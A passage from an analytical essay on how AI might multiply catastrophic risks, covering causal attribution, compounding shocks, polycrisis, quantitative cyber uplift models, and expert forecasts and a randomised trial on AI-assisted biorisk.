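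In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) used hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Among people who both smoke and drink, they attributed 75 per cent of cases to smoking and 67 per cent to alcohol. The total across all causes has no upper limit. In the 1970s, scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 per cent was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland called this rebuttal fallacious because it assumed that each case has a single cause. For the same reason, even if war and disease account for most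 catastrophic risk, that does not show that AI contributes little to it.

"The share of the risk due to AI" therefore has several defensible values. In the tense world, it is 37.5 per cent if it means the share of the risk that removing AI would avert, 12.5 per cent if it counts only the catastrophe that AI would cause without tension, and 25 per cent if AI and tension split the two joint catastrophes equally. In the calm world, removing AI would avert a larger share of the risk, 50 per cent, but would prevent only a third as many catastrophes as in the tense world.

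The share of a joint effect attributed to one risk can depend heavily on how the interaction is counted. In *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) analysed a study of 1,836 people with lung cancer and 1,452 without it. They attributed about 51 per cent of the joint effect of smoking and a particular genetic variant to smoking alone, 48 per cent to the interaction and less than 1 per cent to the variant alone. The variant therefore accounts for almost half of the joint effect if the interaction is assigned to it, and almost none otherwise.

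Some methods force the total to 100 per cent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by assigning weights to classes of causal combination rather than to each exposure separately. But any rule for dividing a joint class between AI and tension would still be a convention.

The answer also depends on which factor varies among the cases observed. Rothman and Greenland described a trait called yellow shanks, which appears in certain strains of fowl fed on yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. In the same way, if a harm required both AI and global tension, an analyst would tend to blame whichever one had increased during the period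 studied.

### What a multiplier claim must state

A usable claim that AI multiplies a risk has to include the outcome, the baseline, the scale and the level of the other factor. For the invented table, the claim could be that widespread AI raises the ten-year probability of a global catastrophe by three percentage points, from 5 to 8 per cent, if international tension is acute. The outcome should include a time period and a threshold of harm.

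The level of the other factor is the easiest of these to leave out, because an average can hide it. If tension is acute in 20 per cent of decades with or without AI, AI adds 1.4 percentage points to the average risk, which differs from what it adds in either calm or tense decades. If AI also makes tension acute in 40 per cent of decades instead of 20, the average risk rises from 1.8 to 4.4 per cent, so AI adds 2.6 points. The four risks in the table are the same in both cases, so an analyst who holds the frequency of tension fixed will miss the extra 1.2 points.

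The safest practice is to publish all four risks. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, found that authors often give too little information for readers to judge an interaction on either scale. If a report said only that AI doubles the risk in calm times and multiplies it by 1.6 in tense ones, readers could not tell that a tense world without AI is more dangerous than a calm world with it, or whether the joint effect is more than additive.

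Few published claims about AI come close to this standard, and the data to fill in four cells may never exist, since detecting an interaction generally takes a large sample. But even a guess can have the right form. Ord's estimate for great-power war gave an outcome, a period, a total risk and how much lower he expected that risk to be without such wars, so someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' statement that AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons gives no number to dispute.

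## How shocks compound: overlap, cascade, shared causes and feedback

Shocks compound when their combined harm exceeds the sum of the harms each would do alone. This is an interaction on the additive scale, applied to harm instead of probability. In an invented example, with a milder epidemic than the one in the hospital case, the region's ten hospitals have a total of 1,000 beds and 850 patients in an ordinary winter. The epidemic adds 100 patients, which leaves 50 beds free. A cyberattack in an ordinary winter closes 100 beds, which also leaves 50 free. If both happen in the same week, there are 950 patients for 900 beds, and 50 people go without.

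If the region had 1,100 beds, both shocks could strike in the same week and everyone would still get a bed, so the overlap would be a coincidence. With the original 1,000 beds, a worse epidemic that brought in 200 patients would leave 50 people without a bed even if there were no cyberattack. That shortage is the same size as in the compound case, but it comes from one large shock. Stopping the criminals would not reduce it, whereas preventing either shock would have been enough in the compound case.

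### How climate scientists classify compound events

Climate scientists use "compound event" more broadly, for any combination of climate drivers or hazards that contributes to risk, whether or not the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) sorts these events into four types, and AI could play a part in each.

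In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes the impact of a hazard worse, as full wards do in the hospital case. AI could create the precondition if hospitals let an AI system allocate beds for years, staff forget how to do it by hand, and the hospitals then lose the system. In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards together produce an impact. For example, criminals might use AI both to lock a hospital's records and to send patients convincing false messages about where to go.

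A temporally compounding event is a succession of hazards. If AI makes attacks cheap enough, a second gang may strike a hospital that is still restoring its records after the first attack. In a spatially compounding event, hazards in several connected places add up to a larger impact. If a gang used AI to attack four neighbouring regions at once, each would lose the places it normally turns to for help.

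The types describe how events are arranged, and one case can fit several of them. The original hospital case is preconditioned if the shortage of beds counts as background, and temporally compounding if the epidemic counts as the first hazard. The typology also doesn't explain why the events occurred together, which someone needs to know to prevent them. Zscheischler and colleagues wrote that scientists were only beginning to learn how to quantify and predict compound events, even though they have long weather records, and analysts of AI have much less data.

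### A second shock before recovery

A shock uses up reserves. In a hospital, staff work through their leave, managers spend the emergency budget, and technicians rely on backup machines. For some time afterwards, a second shock that the hospital could normally absorb may do serious damage, even if it is unrelated to the first.

A simple model gives the chance of such an overlap. Suppose shocks arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and recovery takes T years. Divide the recovery period into n short slices. The chance of a shock in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance that every slice passes without one is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance that at least one more shock arrives during recovery is therefore

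1 − exp(−rT)

Multiplying this by r gives the average number of shocks per year that are soon followed by another. The values of r and T in the table are invented.

| Case | Shocks a year (r) | Years to recover (T) | Chance of another shock during recovery | Overlaps a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 0.20 |
| AI makes shocks more frequent | 0.75 | 1 | 53% | 0.40 |
| AI slows recovery | 0.5 | 1.5 | 53% | 0.26 |
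| AI does both | 0.75 | 1.5 | 68% | 0.51 |
| AI speeds up recovery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% | 0.11 |
| AI makes shocks more frequent and speeds up recovery | 0.75 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.23 |

If AI raises both the frequency of shocks and the recovery time by half, the chance of an overlap rises from 39 to 68 per cent, and the number of overlaps a year rises about 2.6-fold. Most of that increase comes from frequency. A 50 per cent rise in frequency alone doubles the number of overlaps, while a 50 per cent rise in recovery time alone adds only about a third. When frequency (r) multiplied by recovery time (T) is small, the number of overlaps a year is close to r²T. Frequency is squared because more frequent shocks mean both more first shocks and a greater chance that a second follows before recovery.

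AI could also help hospitals recover, for instance by rebuilding damaged systems faster. In the last row of the table, attacks are 50 per cent more frequent than in the baseline, but recovery takes half as long. The chance that another attack hits before recovery is complete falls from 39 per cent to 31 per cent, yet the region has slightly more overlaps a year because it suffers more attacks. Recovery would have to take about five months instead of a year to offset the rise in frequency.

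The model assumes that shocks arrive independently and at a constant average rate. It would underestimate overlaps if criminals waited for full wards, and overestimate them if hospitals tightened their defences after an attack. It also assumes that recovery always takes the same time. Recovery could take far longer than usual after a hazard that can bypass established response and recovery capacity, and Stauffer and colleagues listed this ability among the traits that the worst hazards share. The model also counts overlaps but doesn't measure harm, and in the region with 1,100 beds an overlap did no extra damage.

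Even so, in the baseline row, where nothing links one shock to another, 39 per cent of shocks are followed by another during recovery. Frequent overlaps are therefore not evidence that one crisis is causing the next.

### One failure causes another

In a cascade, the second failure would not have happened without the first. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) gave the example in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause more power cuts. Power companies need communication links to control their equipment, and those links need electricity. A fault in either network can therefore spread to the other, return to a different part of the first, and go on to disrupt the telephones.

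AI could start a cascade or extend one. Kolt and colleagues imagined a faulty AI system releasing untreated sewage from a wastewater plant, harming people's health and marine life. They expected the danger to grow as an AI system is connected to more systems, and to be less severe for AI that works in a closed setting.

Connections can also stop a cascade. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argued that dense, fast links let local failures spread further, but accepted that the same links help with repairs by bringing in nearby supplies. In the hospital case, moving patients by ambulance from the four damaged hospitals can save them or overwhelm the other six, depending on how many beds are free when they arrive. A region could plan to postpone routine operations as soon as one hospital fails, so that the others have room. Stauffer and colleagues called measures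 that slow or halt a growing disaster "circuit-breakers".

### Several systems rely on one component

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing. If four hospitals lose their records because of one supplier's faulty update, the failure has not spread between hospitals, so better barriers between them would not have helped.

Foundation models, large AI models that developers adapt for many products, create this kind of dependence. A small defect in the model can turn up in every product built on it, and an attack that works against one product may work against the others. Kolt and colleagues cited research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice, so a fault in one use may point to faults in uses that seem unrelated. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial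 Intelligence*, described a field in which a few frontier models and datasets dominate. Sharing a model also has a benefit, since a developer who repairs it can repair it for everyone.

A common-cause failure can look like a cascade because many systems go down at about the same time. Investigators can often tell them apart by the order of events. A cascade spreads along connections, so the failures should come in sequence, while a shared fault can cause failures in unconnected places at once. Isolating the first hospital to fail might stop a cascade, but the region would need a second software supplier to guard against a shared fault.

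### Harms that reinforce each other

Sometimes the effects of a harm make the original harm worse. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) described a loop that they believe has operated in Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka, among other countries. Economic turmoil creates grievances that help populist leaders win power. The leaders cut economic ties with the rest of the world, which generally makes the turmoil worse. They then blame foreigners or internal enemies, and the new grievances strengthen their hold on power. Policymakers caught in this kind of loop may be unable to fix either the economy or the politics without first fixing the other.

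Kolt and colleagues gave a milder example involving software. Algorithms that predict house prices influence what people pay, and those payments become the data for the next predictions. They also worried about AI systems that control the water supply for cooling data centres. If such a system ran in a data centre it helped to cool, a fault in the water supply could shut the system down, which would make the supply harder to restore.

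Some feedback loops die out because each round adds less harm than the one before. Some crises also dampen each other. Lawrence and colleagues mentioned that a stock market crash could bring down communications and so slow the panic selling.

### Thresholds

A system can often absorb growing stress with little visible effect until it reaches a limit. Homer-Dixon and colleagues called the point where stress exceeds a society's capacity to cope "overload". They expressed it as a ratio of stress to capacity that rises above one, provided that researchers can measure the two independently. If the only evidence of overload is the breakdown it is meant to explain, the explanation cannot be proved wrong or used to make predictions.

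They also distinguished stresses that multiply, where each is necessary for the overload, from stresses that add, where any one could be sufficient. The example of the beds shows that these categories can overlap. Extra patients and closed beds add up, yet it took both to exceed the limit.

The region can recover from exceeding its limit of 1,000 beds, because beds become free again in spring. Other thresholds separate one lasting state from another, and a system that crosses one does not return by itself. Lawrence and colleagues compared such a system to a ball in a basin. Slow stresses, such as rising debt or a warming climate, make the basin shallower. A sudden event that would once have only jostled the ball can then knock it over the rim, and it may settle in a different basin. Removing the cause is often not enough to bring it back, a property called hysteresis. If half of a hospital's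 nurses resigned after the bad winter and the hospital closed, recovering the stolen records a week later would not reopen it.

Thresholds make learning from experience dangerous, because a risky practice may bring only benefits until it does permanent damage. They also make AI's contribution hard to judge, because an AI-assisted attack that could be a nuisance to a hospital when it is well staffed could close it for good when it is short of staff.

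### Polycrisis and the crises of 2007–08

The complexity theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, but it became widely known only after the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos. Many people use it for any run of bad news. Lawrence and colleagues proposed limiting it to crises in several global systems that are causally entangled, not just simultaneous, and that significantly damage humanity's prospects. Under their definition, the combined harm must differ from the sum of the separate harms, and will usually be greater.

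They also required a crisis to actually harm many people in a short time. By this standard, the Cuban Missile Crisis was only an acute risk of a crisis. They did not specify how much harm a polycrisis must do, though they said it need not approach a global catastrophe.

The food, fuel and financial crises of 2007–08 are a good test of the idea. Average global food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Crude oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 in the first half of 2008, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. That September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and banks around the world stopped doing business with partners whose finances they could no longer judge. Lawrence and colleagues counted these events as an earlier polycrisis, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues had already tried to trace the links between them.

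The links between fuel and food are the clearest. Modern farms run on diesel and fertiliser, so expensive oil made food more expensive to grow. It also encouraged farmers to grow crops for biofuel, a shift reinforced by a 2005 American mandate that fuel producers blend in a set proportion of biofuel. Grain stocks were already low, and a long drought in Australia reduced supplies further. Several countries, including India and Vietnam, then banned food exports to protect their own people, which created a feedback loop by pushing world prices higher still. Food riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

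The link from fuel to finance is more doubtful. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggested that the crisis may have begun in distant American suburbs, where many residents had shaky finances and long drives to work. In their account, when petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, more of these residents could not afford their homes, defaults soared, and the securities that banks had built on their mortgages lost value. They acknowledged that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. To support their account, they quoted the economist James Hamilton, who found that in several American cities foreclosures rose with distance from the centre and that house prices in 2007 tended to fall in areas with longer commutes. But those prices were falling a year before petrol reached $4, so the $4 price cannot have started the decline, although earlier oil price rises may have contributed. Areas with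 longer commutes may also have had riskier loans.

Finance first pushed oil prices up, then down. Years of easy credit had helped Asian economies grow, which raised demand for oil. The financial crash then cut demand so sharply that oil lost nearly $100 a barrel in three months, easing the fuel crisis for buyers. Researchers still dispute whether financial speculation also drove up food prices, with some studies finding a strong effect and others very little.

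Food production recovered quickly. Farmers in the major wheat and maize exporting countries grew 25 to 30 per cent more the following year, although prices generally stayed above their 1990s levels. The three crises were therefore linked, but much more closely in some places than in others, and the links did not always make things worse.

### Is it "just history happening"?

At Davos, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed polycrisis as "just history happening", according to Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times*. The international relations scholar Daniel Drezner was slightly more sympathetic in *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, and thought the word's advocates were trying to name a real worry about how vulnerable a more interconnected world is. The historian Harold James (2024) argued that such moments are nothing new and tend to produce innovations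 that leave people richer and safer.

In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) made a different criticism, directed mainly at the historian Adam Tooze. He argued that the concept piles up facts where it should offer a structural explanation. That is a fair criticism of a newspaper column that lists a war, a drought and a bank failure and calls them a polycrisis, but it applies less well to the loop of food prices and export bans, which explains why one event made another worse.

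Lawrence and colleagues accepted that polycrises had happened before, but argued that the world is now far more connected. They noted that air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and the value of world trade in goods twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. The trade figure is in current prices, so part of the growth is inflation. Greater connection also doesn't settle the argument with James, since connections can spread remedies as well as failures.

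Their better reply is that researchers can specify the mechanisms and look for them. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) explains two kinds of diagram for this purpose. One arranges stresses, triggers and crises along a timeline, with arrows from causes to effects, and the other shows feedback loops. Lawrence and colleagues criticised the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks because the links record only which risks the surveyed business leaders and experts expect to appear together.

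Each arrow in a causal diagram also needs evidence. Researchers can gather some of it by checking whether the price of rice jumped after each export ban, or by comparing foreclosures among households with similar loans but different commutes. Analysts should remove any arrow that fails such a test.

Testing the broader claim that global crises are becoming synchronised requires a comparison with chance. If global crises struck independently, once every two years on average (an invented rate), about 8 per cent of two-year periods would still contain three or more. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggested using their definition to list the crises of the past century and look for trends. This list would show whether crises cluster more than they would by chance, and whether clustering has become more common.

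## Models that estimate how much AI raises a single threat

To estimate how AI affects several crises at once, analysts first need to know how it affects one. They usually take a threat that exists without AI and split it into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They estimate each factor with and without AI, then multiply the factors in each case. They call the increase over the baseline without AI "uplift".

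The table does this for the invented hospital case.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang each winter | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt paralyses several hospitals | 1 in 200 | 1 in 150 | 1.33 |
| Damage per successful attack | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Expected damage per winter | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2 |

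Ten attempts a winter, each with a 1 in 200 chance of success, give about one successful attack every twenty winters. With AI, fifteen attempts at 1 in 150 give one every ten, as in the earlier version of the case. The expected damage doubles, although attempts rise by only half and the chance of success by a third. The method also makes disagreements easier to settle, because a police officer who thinks there are a dozen gangs can change that row and recalculate the total.

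Some researchers map the steps of a catastrophe without quantifying them, which helps with planning but does not show how much AI adds to the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), for example, traces six kinds of catastrophe from a hazard through an event to its consequences, to identify points where someone could intervene.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

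The Federation of American Scientists organised its 2026 analysis around a formula that American security agencies have long used:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, including their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that results. To get a number from the formula, an analyst has to give each term a unit. One consistent choice is to measure threat in attempts per year, vulnerability as the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence as the average harm per success. Threat is then the product of the first two rows of the hospital table.

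The Federation's analysts argued that AI affects all three terms, but their arguments do not show by how much. It can increase the threat by lowering barriers for newcomers and making existing attackers more capable. It can increase vulnerability by making systems more complex, harder to understand and more dependent on each other. It can make consequences worse by speeding events up, which leaves less time to respond, and by letting harm spread between domains that used to be only loosely connected.

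If AI did raise all three terms, modest increases would compound quickly. Three increases of 30 per cent would multiply the risk by about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). Uncertainty would compound too. If each term might rise by anything from nothing to 60 per cent, the risk might end up anywhere between its current level and about four times that. And if AI helped defenders enough to cut vulnerability by 30 per cent while the other two terms rose by 30 per cent each, the risk would grow by only about 18 per cent.

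### When the factors move together

The formula gives the wrong answer if threat and vulnerability rise and fall together and the analyst multiplies their averages. Suppose half of all winters are quiet, with threat and vulnerability both scored 1, and half are bad, with both scored 3. Each factor averages 2, so multiplying the averages gives 4. But the product is 1 in quiet winters and 9 in bad ones, so its true average is 5.

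The general rule is

mean of (T × V) = (mean of T) × (mean of V) + covariance of T and V

where T is threat, V is vulnerability, and covariance measures how far they move together. Here the covariance is 1. The error can be much larger with three terms. If consequence were also 1 in quiet winters and 3 in bad ones, the averages would multiply to 8, but the true average would be 14. The error can also go the other way. If hospitals strengthened their defences whenever the threat rose, so that each term was 3 when the other was 1, the product would always be 3, and the analyst's answer of 4 would be too high.

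AI might change the covariance itself. Suppose that gangs without AI attack at random, so that threat and vulnerability, which are each either 1 or 3, are unrelated. The true average risk is then 4, and the simple method works. Now suppose that AI helps the gangs recognise when wards are full, so that their attacks coincide with the bad weeks. The average risk rises by a quarter, to 5, but the average threat and the average vulnerability stay the same, so an analyst who compared only those two averages would wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

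Attackers also adapt, and vulnerabilities shift as defences change. The Federation warned that the formula's three terms therefore do not always behave like independent variables, and cited a 2008 article by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox on the formula's limitations in analysing terrorist attacks. If one hospital halves its vulnerability, its risk under the formula also halves, but the gang may attack the hospital next door instead, leaving the region about as badly off as before. The Federation therefore treated the formula as a heuristic, not a literal equation. That seems the right use for it, but a multiplier of 2.2 calculated this way is then only an illustration.

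### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the factors. It comes mainly from researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing risks from AI, and presents nine models of different attacks, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor each year, the chance of success, and damage in dollars.

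They worked through one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They estimated that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4 per cent of attacks succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives a total cost of about $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs came from data. The largest part of the damage, $650,000 for recovery, came from a survey of companies by the security firm Sophos. To estimate the expected ransom of $165,000, Murray and colleagues took a reported average payment of $106,000, scaled it up to about $550,000 using the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey, and assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay. Another survey suggested that 56 per cent pay, but using that figure would increase the damage per attack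 by less than a fifth. The number of criminal groups matters more because the total damage rises in proportion to it, and there is no register of groups to count from. The chance of success is also largely a judgement, informed by industry surveys of how well small companies defend themselves. An outside expert reviewed each baseline model.

The evidence for AI's contribution is thinner. Murray and colleagues used AI systems' existing scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In autumn 2025, the best of these scores were 55 per cent on one benchmark and 12.5 per cent on the other. To convert such scores into more attacks or greater damage, they relied on the judgement of nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 they had approached. The experts estimated each factor for an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty, giving a best guess and a plausible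 range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

This took so much work that the researchers did it for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware against smaller businesses. For the other eight, they had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times and calculates the total for each draw. Each draw took all its factors from a single expert, which kept together the views of, say, someone who expected both more gangs and more successes. This partly avoids the problem with averages.

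In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than in the baseline. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly made attacks more effective or more damaging.

In the other two models, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues gave two reasons. The simulated experts' answers indicated that current AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if AI does nothing to reduce the damage. For example, suppose the baseline damage is 1 unit in nine cases out of ten and 21 units in the tenth, an average of 3. If a simulated expert's estimate raises the usual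 damage to 1.5 units but leaves out the rare disaster, the average falls by half.

Only one of the nine models has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When the researchers combined the factors, the human estimates gave a far larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight models use only simulated experts, so this gap is another reason for caution about their results. Nobody knows the true figure, however, so the human experts may have been wrong.

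*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used the same approach on a smaller scale and with less capable AI. Eleven experts estimated how much AI would help a cybercrime group develop and use malware. They thought the systems then available might raise the chance of success by 5 to 10 per cent, and that a system able to solve the hardest test tasks could raise it much more.

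Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities despite its safeguards, and they did not model defenders improving their systems in response. Both choices raise the estimates, and may raise them too far, although the researchers argued that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. The true average could also be higher than estimated, because experts find it hard to estimate rare and extreme attacks. The method also has trouble with attacks that nobody carries out yet, because their baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but hoped that publishing them would show experts exactly where they disagree.

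### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Ransomware leaves evidence of victims and payments, but epidemics that people cause, whether by accident or on purpose, are so rare that estimates of the risk depend almost entirely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

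The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The median rose to 1.5 per cent, five times as high, if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, these measures would remove nearly all the risk that AI had added. But screening would also stop some people who don't use AI, so part of the fall may be unrelated to AI.

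These are all judgements, and the factor of five is not quite the effect of AI. The 0.3 per cent was a forecast for the world the experts expected, which already included some AI, so the survey had no baseline without AI. A conditional forecast also reflects both what the condition would cause and what it would be evidence of, as in the earlier example of gangs that adopt AI. An expert might raise the forecast only because AI matching top virologists by early 2026 would be a sign that AI in general was advancing quickly.

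Most participants expected AI to match a top team only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An expert who stood by both answers should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

A later survey makes it doubtful that experts in general made this change. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues reported forecasts by 77 people whom the same institute surveyed in August 2025 or later. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, also including one that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups of forecasters differed, so this does not show that anyone was inconsistent. But when experts predict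 that a hypothetical AI capability would raise the risk fivefold, expert forecasts may not rise that much once the capability exists.

The forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter at 1 per cent or more. The second figure is 200 times the first, a much larger difference than the factor of five for AI.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a third estimate, which calculates the risk from separate factors rather than from people's direct estimates of it. The paper uses historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events to convert AI test results into an annual risk. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability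 that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which corresponds to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing these deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the assumed severity of an epidemic.

The two approaches give fairly similar multipliers, between four and seven. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both use expert judgement and they cover different outcomes, one limited to lone attackers and the other including any human cause.

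### A randomised trial with novices

All of these estimates assume that AI makes people better at difficult practical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged that existing studies of this question were at an early stage and often speculative, and argued that answering it requires both a sound account of how AI could raise the risk and a robust way to test that account. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site had run the previous summer. It tested one part of such an account.

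The trial had 153 participants with little relevant experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus, using harmless stand-ins. Active Site gave them the materials but very little instruction. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Because the assignment was random, researchers could attribute any difference between the groups beyond random variation to AI, which they could not do with an expert survey.

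The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) did, against 6.6 per cent (about five) in the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, since even ten successes against five would not have been significant.

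Hong and co-authors also pooled the results for individual tasks, which gave them more data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. This estimate counts for less than the main result because they calculated it after seeing the data, when researchers have more freedom to choose an analysis that shows an effect. The trial is good evidence against the AI of mid-2025 giving novices a very large benefit, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none.

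It also shows why multiplying the effects of AI on separate steps is unsafe. If AI made each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed and these effects multiplied, people with AI would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The observed ratio was 0.8. There were so few successes that chance could explain the gap, but links between the tasks could too, for example if the same few capable people completed all of them with or without AI.

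Before the results came out, the 77 forecasters' median prediction was a success rate of 12 per cent with only the internet and more than double that, 27 per cent, with AI. The virologists' median predictions, 30 and 40 per cent, were furthest from the result. The superforecasters' were closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, but they too expected AI to help more than it did.

Together, the earlier survey and this trial suggest that experts make two different mistakes. They underestimated how soon AI would do well on a difficult virology test, and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. A risk estimate that corrects only the first mistake will be too high, and one that corrects only the second may be too low. One trial is not enough to show that the second mistake is general, but it is a reason to distrust models that predict attacks directly from test scores.

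### From a laboratory task to an outbreak

Success at the tasks is only one factor in the risk of an outbreak. The participants were given all their materials, whereas an attacker would need a motive, would have to obtain materials without being caught, and would have more work to do after these tasks. The spread of the disease would then depend on the pathogen and the public health response. An AI that doubled novices' success in the laboratory would barely change the risk if nearly all of them still failed at another stage. But it could raise the risk more than the trial suggests if an attacker had years instead of eight weeks, or if the prospect of success led more people to try.

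Some of the existing risk does not involve novices. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold improvement in the laboratory little more than doubled the forecast risk. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the result fits if novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3, and trained scientists, states and accidents that AI would not affect account for the other 0.2. Multiplying the novices' share by five and adding the 0.2 gives 0.7. If half of the participants succeeded with AI, the same split would give 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3 per cent.

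This kind of dilution applies to any threat with several sources. If a share s of the baseline risk comes from the people whom AI helps, and AI multiplies that share by k, the total risk grows by a factor of

1 + s × (k − 1)

With s at one third and k at five, the factor is about 2.3. An analyst who takes k from a laboratory trial and applies it to the whole risk assumes that s is 1. The trial did not include trained scientists. AI might help them too, perhaps more than it helps novices, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

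When the forecasters learned the real results, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 did not change their forecasts, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. A small change is reasonable, because the trial measured only one factor and tested AI that developers were about to replace.

The same point limits what can be concluded from the trial about the AI of 2026. Later models may give better advice about failed experiments or interpret photographs of them more accurately, and more people now have practice in using AI. Novices still might not do better, because clumsy handling or a contaminated sample could ruin their experiments. The forecasters expected only a slight improvement if the trial were repeated, with 7 per cent of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But experts have underestimated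 AI's progress on virology tests before, so these forecasts cannot replace a new trial with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling.

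## Models in which several risks act on one another

The table of gangs, attempts and damage in the hospital case had no row for the epidemic, even though the epidemic turned locked records into a disaster. To include it, analysts need a model in which risks affect each other. The simplest are maps of what people believe, and the most demanding are simulations that analysts could compare with real events.

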